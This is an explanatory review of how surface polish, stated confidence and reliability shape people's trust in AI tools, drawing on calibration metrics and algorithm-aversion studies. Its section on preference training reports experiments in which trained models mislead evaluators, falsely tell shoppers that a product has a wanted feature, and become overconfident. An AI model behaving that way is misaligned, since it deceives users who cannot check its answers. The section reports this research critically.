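# Surface quality, reliability and trust in AI tools

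## What trust, reliance and calibration mean

Users of AI tools such as chatbots often have no practical way to check the answers they get. They may lack the knowledge, the time or access to the facts, and may have turned to the tool for that reason. They can see the answer itself, including how well it reads, how sure it sounds and whether it cites anything. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have written about trust in automation since the 1970s, when the machines were mostly autopilots and industrial controllers. Their vocabulary also applies to chatbots, with a few adjustments.

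In July 2025 the website of an Australian travel company, Tasmania Tours, published an AI-written article recommending the hot springs at Weldborough, a remote Tasmanian town that has never had any. The article listed them among the seven best in Tasmania for 2026 (Euronews, 2026). According to The Independent's *Tourists flock to fake hot springs created by AI*, it mentioned "therapeutic minerals" and included matching AI-generated pictures. By September visitors were asking the local hotelier about the springs. The company's owner told reporters that the AI's articles were sometimes "perfect and really good" and sometimes completely wrong (The New Daily, 2026). Readers could not tell from the page whether this article was accurate.

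This case alone proves little. The visitors may have trusted the tour company more than the writing, and some may not have known that an AI tool wrote the article. But it raises a question that can be studied: when people believe an AI tool, how much does the look of its output influence them, and how much does its record of being right?

### Trust, reliance and reliability

The standard account comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on people who work with automated systems. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a human or machine will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is what the person then does. They connect the two using a model from social psychology in which beliefs about the machine shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads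 to action if circumstances allow, which they often don't. An operator who trusts a controller may have no time to switch it on, and one who doubts it may use it anyway because they doubt their own skill more.

Reliability is a property of the tool. It can mean the share of answers the tool gets right on the task at hand, though this definition will need refining.

People can trust or rely on a system more than its reliability warrants, or less. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a faulty navigation system for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit. Trust and reliance can also differ from each other. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) measured both in 298 participants who played the part of staff in a university support office. They judged whether each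 of 15 students would graduate or drop out, with a prediction from a simulated AI to help them, and then filled in a trust questionnaire. Trust scores correlated only weakly with the rate of agreement with the AI (r = 0.25), so differences in one account for about 6% of the variation in the other. The correlation is weak partly because people can agree with a prediction when they would have reached the same verdict alone. Even so, a survey in which people say they distrust AI is weak evidence about what they do with its answers, and a log of accepted answers is weak evidence about what they believe.

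Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Trust above that level is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) apply this scheme to chatbots in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* and call distrust "undertrust". Lee and See also ask for resolution and specificity. Resolution means that a difference in capability produces a comparable difference in trust. Specificity means that trust attaches to particular functions and moments. If someone trusts a chatbot as much for a legal citation as for a recipe, their trust has low specificity, however high or low that trust is.

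People do not always distinguish trust from reliance when they talk about themselves. One of the 192 people Ryser and colleagues surveyed reported trusting ChatGPT's information 100% where a mistake would be acceptable, and 70% to 80% where the answer had to be correct. Higher stakes do not make a tool less accurate, so the respondent seems to be using "trust" to describe a threshold for acting on an answer, which is a matter of reliance.

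### Surface quality

Surface quality covers the features of an output that a reader can see without checking whether it is true, including fluency, length, tone, formatting, pictures, professional layout and the presence of citations. A reader can see that an answer cites a court case, for example, but has to search to learn whether the case exists and supports the point. The definition leaves open how closely surface quality tracks accuracy, which has to be measured and may differ from tool to tool.

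Lee and See reported that trust often depends on features with no obvious link to what a system can do. In one online survey of more than 1,400 people, a website's credibility depended heavily on factors such as its speed, a listed street address and photographs of the organisation. Pilots were more likely to follow an aid's advice blindly when the aid included detailed pictures. Drawing on earlier experiments, Ryser and colleagues list similar features for chatbots: references (even fabricated ones), clear structure, fluent wording and a confident tone.

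The older research also has plenty of evidence that people respond to performance. When an automatic controller had faults, operators trusted it less, but their trust in similar, independent controllers held up. Display features can also carry real information. In one experiment, a signal's brightness indicated how reliable its source was, and participants gave more weight to the reliable sources. Chatbot users may not get the same feedback as operators. An operator sees a pump fail, but a person who reads a wrong summary may never find out that it was wrong, and so never learn from the error.

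### The measures

Call an answer accepted if the user acts on it and rejected if the user sets it aside. Two rates then describe the two ways of going wrong:

overreliance rate = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers

underreliance rate = right answers rejected ÷ all right answers

Appropriate reliance is the remainder, right answers accepted plus wrong answers rejected, usually as a share of all answers.

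When the answer is a number, such as a price or a probability, acceptance comes in degrees. Researchers then ask for a first estimate, show the advice, ask again, and compute the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A person who guesses 40, sees advice of 60 and settles on 55 has moved 15 of the 20 points toward the advice, a weight of 0.75. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. The formula does not include the quality of the advice, so 0.75 may be too high for a poor adviser and too low for an excellent one. For yes-or-no decisions, the equivalent measure is the switch rate, the share of disagreements in which a person abandons their first choice. The switch rate averaged 35% among the participants in Spillner and colleagues' study who had to commit to a choice before seeing the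 prediction.

Other measures need a stated confidence for each answer, say 70% or 90%. Expected calibration error sorts the answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence. It then compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers in that bin that were right:

expected calibration error = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share right in bin − average confidence in bin|

A score of zero means that answers held with 70% confidence turn out right 70% of the time, and so on up the scale. Discrimination is a different matter. Take every possible pair of one right answer and one wrong answer, and count how often the right one got the higher confidence:

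discrimination = pairs in which the right answer has higher confidence ÷ all such pairs

A tie usually counts as half, so guessing scores 0.5, while a perfect separation of right from wrong scores 1. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) apply both measures to the confidence that AI agents report in their own work. The formulas work equally well for users' confidence in a tool, and some experiments apply them to both kinds of confidence and report the difference as a calibration gap or a discrimination gap.

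### A worked example

Suppose a tool answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. One user accepts all 100 answers. A second has heard that the tool is right 80% of the time and accepts 80 answers at random. A third can tell right answers from wrong ones.

| User | Right, accepted | Wrong, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, rejected | Overreliance rate | Underreliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
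| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Accepts 80 at random | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 80% | 20% |
| Tells right from wrong | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0% | 0% |

The random user's average trust exactly matches the tool's accuracy. If this user states 80% confidence in every answer, the expected calibration error is zero. Yet they accept 16 wrong answers and reject 16 right ones, so they handle 68 answers correctly, compared with 80 for the user who accepts everything. Their discrimination is 0.5, which is chance level.

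A user can also discriminate perfectly between right and wrong answers but be badly calibrated. Suppose the third user has 90% confidence in each right answer and 40% in each wrong one. The calibration error is 0.16, because the user is underconfident in the right answers and overconfident in the wrong ones. This user is still far better placed to decide which answers to accept than the perfectly calibrated user.

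Accepting a random share of answers equal to the tool's accuracy never beats both accepting everything and rejecting everything, even when some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose a tool gets 80 of 100 answers right, and accepting a wrong answer does *c* times as much harm as rejecting a right one. The total harm is 20*c* from accepting everything, 80 from rejecting everything, and 16*c* + 16 from accepting 80% at random. Accepting everything does the least harm when *c* is below 4, and rejecting everything does the least when *c* is above 4. At exactly 4, all three policies do equal harm. A user who knows only the tool's overall accuracy can therefore sensibly decide only whether to use it for this kind of task at all. To do better, they need something that separates its good answers from its bad ones, and surface quality would work if it differed between the two.

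Participants in Spillner and colleagues' experiment came close to behaving like the random user. The simulated AI was right on 11 of 15 cases, or 73%. Participants agreed with it 73% of the time on average, which looks like ideal calibration, but their final decisions were also right only 73% of the time. Together, these figures imply that the average participant accepted about two of the AI's four errors and rejected about two of its eleven correct predictions. Accepting predictions at random at the same rate would have meant accepting about three of the four errors, so participants had some ability to tell correct predictions from errors, but not enough to be more accurate than the AI alone.

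### What "reliable" can mean

Two tools with 80% accuracy can behave quite differently. One might get the same 80 out of 100 questions right on every run, while the other might have an 80% chance of getting each question right on any run. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish such tools with a consistency score, the average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the success rate on repeated runs of one task. The first tool scores 1 and the second 0.36. Users of the second tool could ask a question several times and check whether the answers differ. This wouldn't expose the first tool's errors, but its users could learn which questions not to give it.

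Consistency is one of four dimensions of reliability that Rabanser and colleagues take from safety engineering. Robustness means that performance holds up when the wording of a request or the surrounding software changes. Predictability means that the tool's stated confidence shows where it will fail. Safety means that failures do limited harm. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that large recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

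Engineers define reliability as performing an intended function over a stated period and under stated conditions. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) uses this definition and treats average accuracy on a benchmark as a measure of capability only. It counts a system as behaving reliably when it detects a gap in its own reasoning and hands the question to a person, even though it gives no answer. It also argues that evidence of reliability can stop being valid when the model, its data or its software tools change. This is a problem for ordinary users, whose good experience with a chatbot may have been with an earlier version.

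*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of meaning matters. It is a test of 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change names, order or layout. Each model answered each question six times. The single-try score is the share of correct answers. A family's strict score estimates the chance that four tries at each of its four questions, 16 in all, would all be right. For a question answered correctly *k* times out of six, the chance that four tries drawn from the six are all correct is C(*k*, 4) ÷ C(6, 4), where C(*k*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four tries from *k*. The strict score is the product of these chances for the four questions. Six correct answers out of six give 1, but five give only 5 ÷ 15,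 so one wrong answer in a family's 24 runs cuts its score to a third.

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try. On the strict score, which requires all 16 tries to be right, they averaged 86%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. Small gaps between models also widened, with Claude Opus 5.5 trailing GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and by 29.4 on the strict score. If errors had occurred at random on 3% of tries, a model would have got all 16 right only about 61% of the time. The leading models did better because their errors were concentrated on particular questions. Across all 18 models in the main comparison, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on every run, and half from questions that it got right on only some runs.

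These error rates don't represent everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had answered wrongly while the test was being built, and 16 correct answers in a row is a hard standard for anyone. People working alone got 91% of the original questions right on one attempt, but nobody tested them on the repeated version. Still, the comparison shows that, on the same questions, a tool can look nearly perfect by one reasonable meaning of reliability and clearly imperfect by another.

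An AI judge also read one failed response for each question that a model got wrong in the test, and found that 19% of these responses expressed doubt or gave an alternative answer. The share was 39% for Anthropic's models, 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. Kelly and colleagues did not label the correct responses in the same way, so their data do not show whether a doubtful tone would have helped a reader spot the mistakes.

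## Why polished output can stop indicating reliable output

Before language models, readers had some reason to take good prose as a sign of good work. Writing well took time and skill, and people who put effort into the prose had often put effort into the content too. A chatbot produces fluent prose just as easily whether the content is right or wrong. Several mechanisms could lead people to keep trusting polish, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

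### Polish as a signal

In economics, a signal is a visible feature that observers use to infer a quality they can't see. It works only if those who have the quality display the feature more often than those who lack it. Polish therefore indicates care only if careful work is polished more often than careless work.

Suppose half of all work is careful, and 70% of careful work and 20% of careless work is polished. Out of 100 pieces, 35 are careful and polished and 10 are careless and polished, so the probability that a polished piece is careful is 35 ÷ 45, or 0.78. For an unpolished piece, it is 0.27. Suppose everyone then starts using a writing tool, and 95% of both careful and careless work is polished. The probability that a polished piece is careful falls to 0.5, the same as for a piece picked at random. People are as careful as before, but polish no longer helps readers identify careful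 work.

Polish can even become a sign of carelessness. If half of all work is careful, and only careless writers adopt the tool, so that 95% of careless work is polished while the share for careful work stays at 70%, a polished piece has a 42% chance of being careful.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, found a reversal of this kind among preprints, the papers that scientists post before peer review. They used word frequencies to identify abstracts that a language model had probably helped to write, and measured writing complexity by sentence length and syllables per word. As a rough measure of merit, they checked whether a journal or conference had published the paper by June 2024. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers with no sign of AI help, but with a lower chance among AI-assisted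 papers. The same pattern appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference.

Complexity is an imperfect measure of polish, since long words and sentences make a text harder to read. The detector also misses authors who heavily edit a model's draft, as Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge. The papers it flagged may therefore come disproportionately from people who didn't edit the draft and were careless in other ways too. If so, the reversal partly reflects unedited AI prose rather than AI help in general. Either way, an editor who treated complex writing as a sign of merit would have misjudged these papers.

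Polish is an even weaker sign of reliability when someone is reading answers from a single chatbot. Nearly all the answers are polished, so readers can't use polish to tell the right ones from the wrong ones. It might still help them tell reliable chatbots from unreliable ones, if the unreliable ones write worse.

### Ease of reading

A reader who takes polish as a sign of care could stop doing so once everything is polished. But people also tend, more automatically, to judge information as true when it is easy to take in, a quality psychologists call processing fluency. In 1977 Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino had students rate the truth of plausible statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. Ratings rose for repeated statements, whether they were true or false, which is known as the illusory truth effect. In 1999 Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz found a small effect without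 repetition. People were more likely to call a statement true when its colour made it easy to read.

The explanation assumes that people notice how easy a statement is to process but mistake the reason for it. Ease can be a useful guide to truth, because people who mostly encounter true statements will find true ones more familiar. In 2007 Christian Unkelbach reversed the usual tendency to judge easily read statements true by training participants on statements in which the easily read ones were usually false. But the participants learned this from feedback, which chatbot users often lack.

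When a chatbot repeats an answer, the repetition may not be new evidence that the answer is right. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) put trivia questions to two models and then asked each question three more times. DeepSeek Flash repeated four of its nine errors all three times, and Claude Sonnet 5 repeated two of its eight. Users may find such errors more believable, but this is a guess from the older research, which mostly used single sentences. Testing it on chatbot prose would require experiments that vary features such as tone and length while keeping accuracy fixed.

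### The confidence heuristic

People tend to take confidence as a sign of competence, a habit psychologists call the confidence heuristic. In experiments Paul Price and Eric Stone published in 2004, participants compared two fictional financial advisers who estimated the probability that stocks would rise. Participants tended to prefer the adviser who gave more extreme probabilities, although the other was better calibrated. People can revise this judgement when they see errors. In a 2007 study by Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues, a witness who had been confident about a mistaken detail lost more credibility than one who had been unsure of it.

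The heuristic works if confident advisers are more often right, and researchers have tested this for AI by asking models to state their confidence as a number. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, the newest from 2025. Their average confidence was 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. The gap depended on difficulty, and confidence was most inflated where errors were most common. In one task, models guessed the age at which a person would die and estimated the chance that their guess was within a given number of years. For a margin of one year, their average estimate was 34%, but only 10% of guesses were that close. With a 20-year margin they were underconfident, estimating 81% when the correct figure was 92%.

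Some newer models' confidence matches their accuracy much more closely. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) compares the two on that task. Most of the models in its June 2026 group were overconfident, by up to 29 percentage points. In the July group, GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy, and Claude Fable 5 was underconfident by 5.7 points. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that the newest flagship models' verdicts also fit their stated confidence better than earlier models' did, though a verdict can fit a model's stated confidence and still be wrong.

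The improvement doesn't extend to every new model. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 four-option multiple-choice questions and computed a Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better, and someone who guessed every answer and always said 25% would score 0.1875 on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer (0.105). Five models did worse than the guesser would. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the more recent models tested, had the worst score, 0.367.

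Users who compare tools by how confident they sound can misjudge which is more reliable. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a chart-reading quiz in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both reported average confidence of 98%, but GPT-5.6 Sol got 97% of the answers right and Gemini 84%. The quiz had only 34 underlying questions.

### Training on human preferences

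Developers train chatbots partly on people's choices between pairs of answers. They use these choices to fit a reward model, which predicts which answer people would prefer, and then adjust the chatbot to score well on that model. This can make answers more accurate, because people prefer correct answers when they can recognise them. When they can't, an answer that merely looks right earns the same reward, and training favours the features that made it look right.

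*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) found that in a sample of the training data for several reward models, annotators chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one of the two had a list. The answers with lists may have been better in other ways, so the researchers also wrote pairs of answers that differed mainly in length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Human judges slightly disfavoured answers with more of these features (an average correlation of −0.12), while a reward model, which is meant to predict human choices, favoured them (+0.36).

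Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affected people who judged the results. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program. The last two columns give the overreliance rate on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

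| Task and source of reward | Evaluators' errors, before | Evaluators' errors, after | Wrong outputs accepted, before | Wrong outputs accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, judgements on the same task | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passage questions, general chatbot preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

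The outputs became hardly any more accurate. But Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll describe serious flaws in the training in their ICLR Blogposts article, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* In the passage task, the reward model never saw the passage, and the chatbot saw so little of it that about 87% of the training questions were unanswerable. As a result, the training could reward persuasive arguments but had almost no way to reward correct ones. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full text and switched to a newer model, training on general preferences raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They fixed only the passage task, one of three set-ups, and did not repeat the human evaluation.

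Despite its flaws, the original experiment shows what can happen when the reward depends on how an answer looks and hardly at all on whether it is right. It can't show how often commercial training rewards answers this way.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a small model in a simulated shop, before and after training it to maximise users' immediate satisfaction. The experiment controlled what the model knew about a feature that the customer wanted. When the model had no information about the feature, it claimed that the product had it in 20.9% of cases before training and 84.5% after. When the model had information that the feature was missing or unsuitable, such claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The paper concludes that the training changed what the model asserted much more than the probabilities it assigned internally. If so, the model held information about its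 likely errors that its answers no longer conveyed.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with a standard reward model, and its confidence and accuracy did not change. When they added a penalty for long answers, the answers became shorter, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended trivia. They argue that surface features are correlated, so penalising one can push the model towards another. Training could likewise push models to add citations if users vote for answers that have more of them.

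*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares six open-weight models before and after instruction tuning, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points on average, but expected calibration error rose by 13.1 points. The tuned models were also more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's, by 16 to 27 points on average depending on how the researchers asked. Instruction tuning involves more than training on human preferences, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of preference training. Companies commonly use preference training on their flagship models too, and some July 2026 models are well calibrated, which suggests that it doesn't have to leave a model overconfident.

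### The cost of checking

A user gains from checking an answer only if the error rate times the loss from an error exceeds the cost of the check. If an error costs $100 and a check costs $5, checking is worthwhile only when the error rate is above 5%. The user loses an average of $10 per unchecked answer at a 10% error rate, which is more than the check costs, but only $1 at a 1% error rate.

A more reliable tool can therefore let more errors through. Over 1,000 answers, someone who checks everything from a tool with a 10% error rate spends 5,000 on checking and catches all 100 errors. Someone who checks nothing from a tool with a 1% error rate misses 10 errors and loses 1,000. The second person is still better off and has behaved sensibly. Skipping checks becomes a problem if polish persuades people that a 10% tool is a 1% tool, because they then lose 10,000. It is also a problem when someone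 else bears most of the loss. A user who bears only 20 of the 100 lost per error has no selfish reason to check until the error rate passes 25%.

These calculations assume that a check finds every error. If it finds only half, the break-even error rate doubles to 10%. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the programming evaluators spent slightly longer on programs the model wrote after training (558 seconds, against 540 for programs written before training) and still misjudged more of them, partly because wrong programs passed the evaluators' own tests. Chandna and colleagues point out that a tight limit on program length may have contributed by encouraging dense code.

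Given these costs, it can be reasonable to rely on surface cues if they still give some indication of reliability. Stated confidence often does. In Meyer and colleagues' trivia test, it distinguished right answers from wrong ones with scores of 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Sonnet 5, where 0.5 is chance. It was still somewhat informative in research mathematics. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chances of settling open conjectures and then attempt 87 of them. The estimates scored 0.714.

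The value of such a cue depends on how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose the 10% tool gives 100 answers, and 6 of the 10 wrong ones sound hesitant but only 9 of the 90 right ones do. A user who checks only the hesitant answers spends 75 on 15 checks and loses 400 on the four wrong answers that sounded confident. The total is 475, compared with 500 for checking everything and 1,000 for checking nothing. The user is right to follow the cue, but it saves only 5% over checking everything.

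Suppose a new version of the tool is just as accurate but sounds hesitant in 10% of answers, whether right or wrong. The same habit now costs 950, twice as much as before, because nine of the ten errors go unchecked. Small changes can matter even if the version stays the same. Meyer and colleagues found that rewording the request for a confidence score moved 4% to 9% of answers across an 80% threshold. Ordinary prose may also reveal less than a score the user asks for, since most of the sampled failures in *Humanity's First Exam* contained no expression of doubt. A user who never learns which answers were wrong cannot tell that a cue has stopped working.

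## Experiments on whether people prefer human or AI advice

Readers can often see whether an answer comes from a person or a machine before they judge what it says. For decades, psychologists have tested whether people give advice less weight because it comes from a machine (algorithm aversion) or more weight (algorithm appreciation), and they have found both. In the best-known experiments, the advice came from a statistical model rather than a chatbot.

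### The judge-advisor design

The standard method compares the weight of advice under two labels. Participants make an estimate, see a piece of advice, and then make a second estimate. Researchers tell some participants that the advice came from a person and tell the others that it came from a machine. Everyone gets the same advice and a randomly assigned label, so the label should account for any difference in average weight beyond chance.

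In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked 202 people to guess someone's weight from a photograph. Everyone was then shown an estimate of 163 pounds, which was the average guess of 415 people in an earlier study and one pound below the person's actual weight. Some were told that it was the average estimate of earlier participants, and others that an algorithm had calculated it from earlier participants' estimates. Both descriptions were true. Participants moved their guesses 30% of the way to 163 pounds when it was described as other people's average, and 45% when it was described as an algorithm's calculation.

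The gap is 0.42 in Cohen's *d*, which expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Other tasks gave similar results (the value of *d* for songs is calculated from the published test statistic):

| Task | Participants | Weight, human label | Weight, algorithm label | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing a person's weight | 202 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
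| Forecasting songs' chart positions | 215 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Predicting whom a stranger would find attractive | 286 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Guessing a person's weight (university sample) | 102 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

Logg and colleagues asked 119 specialist researchers to predict the results of the attraction task. On average, the researchers expected participants to give the human advice 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's, but participants gave it about 0.1 less.

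The preference for the algorithm weakened when the alternative was the participant's own judgement. In another experiment, 403 people chose whose estimate would determine their bonus. They chose the algorithm's estimate over another participant's 88% of the time, but over their own only 66% of the time. Some apparent distrust of machines may therefore be confidence in one's own judgement, which also leads people to discount advice from other humans.

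Logg and colleagues also found that expertise mattered when they compared 301 online participants with 70 US national security professionals. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and their forecasts were less accurate than those of lay people who had the algorithm's advice. However, the accuracy comparison rests on only three events, one of which happened even though the advice had put its chance at 12%.

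### What happens after people see errors

Researchers expected aversion largely because of five earlier studies, with 2,367 participants in all, that *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reported. Participants predicted how well business students had done, or how US states ranked by number of departing air passengers. In the first stage of the main studies, some participants saw a statistical model's forecasts alongside the correct answers, some saw a human's (usually their own), some saw both and some saw neither. They then chose whether the model's forecasts or the human's would decide their bonus.

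Human forecasts had 15% to 29% more error than the model's in the student task, and 90% to 97% more in the airline task. Yet in all four studies that varied what people saw before betting, those who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. Among the people who saw both the model's and the human's forecasts, 83% had seen the model do better.

The published test statistics imply a larger effect in the two student studies (a *d* of roughly 0.9 and 0.5) than in the two airline studies (about 0.3 in each). These statistics compare people who saw both forecasters with people who never saw the model perform. The effect was smaller where the model's advantage was larger, so participants may have given some weight to its performance. The airline studies recruited participants online instead of in a university laboratory, which could also explain the difference.

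Feedback on a tool's errors can make people's beliefs about it more accurate and still worsen their decisions about when to use it. In the larger airline study, participants with no experience of either forecaster expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only six correctly. Those who had watched the model expected 15 or 16, which was still far too optimistic. Yet watching it made them more likely to choose the human, the less accurate forecaster, partly because people who were equally confident in the two mostly chose the human.

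People are much less resistant to using an algorithm's forecasts when they can adjust them slightly. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, offered 288 people a model that predicted school students' test percentiles and told them that it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. The model was chosen by 32% of people when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

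In a later study with 816 people, the size of the permitted adjustment hardly affected how many chose to use the model. It was chosen by 47% of those who could not change its forecasts, 71% of those who could adjust them by 10 percentiles or by 5, and 68% of those who could adjust them by 2. An adjustment of two percentiles barely affects the accuracy of a model with an average error of 17.5. Participants who could adjust the forecasts made smaller errors because more of them used the model. Too much freedom could cancel this gain, as in the airline task, where participants who could overrule 10 of 20 forecasts by any amount were more likely to use the model but no more accurate than those who couldn't change it.

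So a feature with almost no bearing on reliability raised reliance by more than 20 percentage points. The extra reliance helped because the model was more accurate than its users. If the model had been worse than its users, the same nominal control would presumably have made them less accurate.

### Reconciling the findings

The two best-known papers, by Dietvorst and by Logg and colleagues, conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that Dietvorst's participants either preferred the model or were indifferent before they saw any errors. Logg's participants got no feedback on accuracy. People may start out willing to use an algorithm and become less willing after seeing it err.

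Seeing machines fail can't fully explain why people resist them, because people also resist machines they have never seen fail. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) list medical decisions and tasks that seem subjective among the areas where consumers are reluctant to use them. Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, propose that people prefer AI only when they see it as more capable than a human at the task and see no need for the task to be tailored to an individual. They tested this by pooling 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. When both conditions held, people preferred AI (*d* = 0.27, 95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37). Otherwise, they preferred humans (*d* = −0.50, −0.63 to −0.37).

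Forecasting a product's sales meets both conditions, according to MIT Sloan, while therapy and job interviews don't. Jackson Lu, who co-wrote the paper, says in MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) that people want a recruiter or doctor "who can see them as distinct from other people". The underlying worry, which psychologists call uniqueness neglect, is that a machine will treat someone's case as average and miss what is special about it.

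The term comes from experiments on medical AI that Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge published in 2019. They concluded that patients prefer human providers. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) reanalysed the data in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider* and found that this held only when the human and the AI had equally good records. When participants knew that the AI had the better record, they clearly preferred it. This is some of the most direct evidence in this literature that telling people a provider's record can outweigh their dislike of AI, at least in hypothetical choices.

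Qin and colleagues' two conditions organise the findings well but leave a lot of variation unexplained. For tasks that meet both conditions, the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* gives an 80% prediction interval of −0.14 to 0.67 with outliers removed. The result of a comparable new study should fall within this range four times out of five, so some studies of such tasks would still find aversion. The framework also rests on comparisons between tasks that can differ in many other ways. Coders, not participants, rated how capable AI seemed and how much each task needed personalization. None of the included articles is later than 2022, so the data provide little evidence about people who use chatbots every day.

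Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, pooled 440 effects from 76,142 people and found a mild overall aversion to AI (*d* = −0.21). They argue that this resistance depends on context, is declining, and is partly a product of research methods.

Aversion was stronger in transport and public safety than in business and management. People preferred human experts to AI by 0.27, but had no preference between AI and non-experts (0.01). This helps explain Logg's results, because the human advice in most of those experiments came from other participants.

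The average effect was −0.42 in studies published from 2015 to 2019, but only −0.12 in those published from 2020 onwards. In the later group, the average for judgements of competence and performance, as opposed to feelings or behaviour, was 0.02, which is practically zero. The change could partly reflect a shift in which tasks and systems researchers chose to study. The newest studies in the pool date from 2023.

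Aversion to AI was twice as large in experiments that showed each participant both a human and an AI option (−0.38) as in experiments that showed only one (−0.19). Zehnle and colleagues also report that effects shrink as studies become more realistic. This is less certain for field settings, where the average of only 21 effects was −0.25, no weaker than the rest.

The two meta-analyses reached conflicting results about robots. Qin and colleagues found more appreciation for physical robots than for algorithms, while Zehnle and colleagues found that aversion was strongest toward robots. The second estimate comes from just 13 effects, so the question remains open.

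### Preference is different from calibration

A gap between how much people rely on advice labeled as human and advice labeled as algorithmic shows which source they prefer, but not whether they rely on either source the right amount. Suppose someone guesses 150 pounds for the person in Logg and colleagues' photograph, who weighed 164, and then receives advice of 163. Moving 45% of the way to the advice under the algorithm label gives about 156, and moving 30% under the human label gives about 154, so the algorithm label leads to a better guess. Had the advice been 120 pounds, the same 15-point gap would have produced guesses of 136.5 and 141, and the algorithm label would have led to a worse guess.

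Logg and colleagues ran one experiment with a standard for how much weight the advice deserved. They told 671 participants that the advice came either from one person picked at random from a pool of 314, or from an algorithm that used the estimates of all 314. To be as accurate as possible, people should give a single stranger's guess about half the weight (0.5) and more or less adopt the average of 314 guesses (a weight of about 1). Participants gave the stranger a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm 0.34, which were too low by about 0.26 and 0.66. They showed algorithm appreciation, in that they gave the algorithm more weight than the person, but they also underrelied on the algorithm far more.

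In Zehnle and colleagues' data, 275 of the 440 effects have no entry for how well the AI performed relative to the human. The rest suggest that performance matters. Average aversion to the AI was 0.53 where it was worse than the human, 0.23 where the two were equal, and 0.11 where the AI was better. The last figure is too small to distinguish from zero, and people did not on average favour the AI even when it was better. A third meta-analysis, *From Tools to Agents*, covers more than 119,000 people and also identifies capability as a driver of acceptance. All these averages concern sources whose quality participants were told about or could observe, whereas most chatbot answers come without such information.

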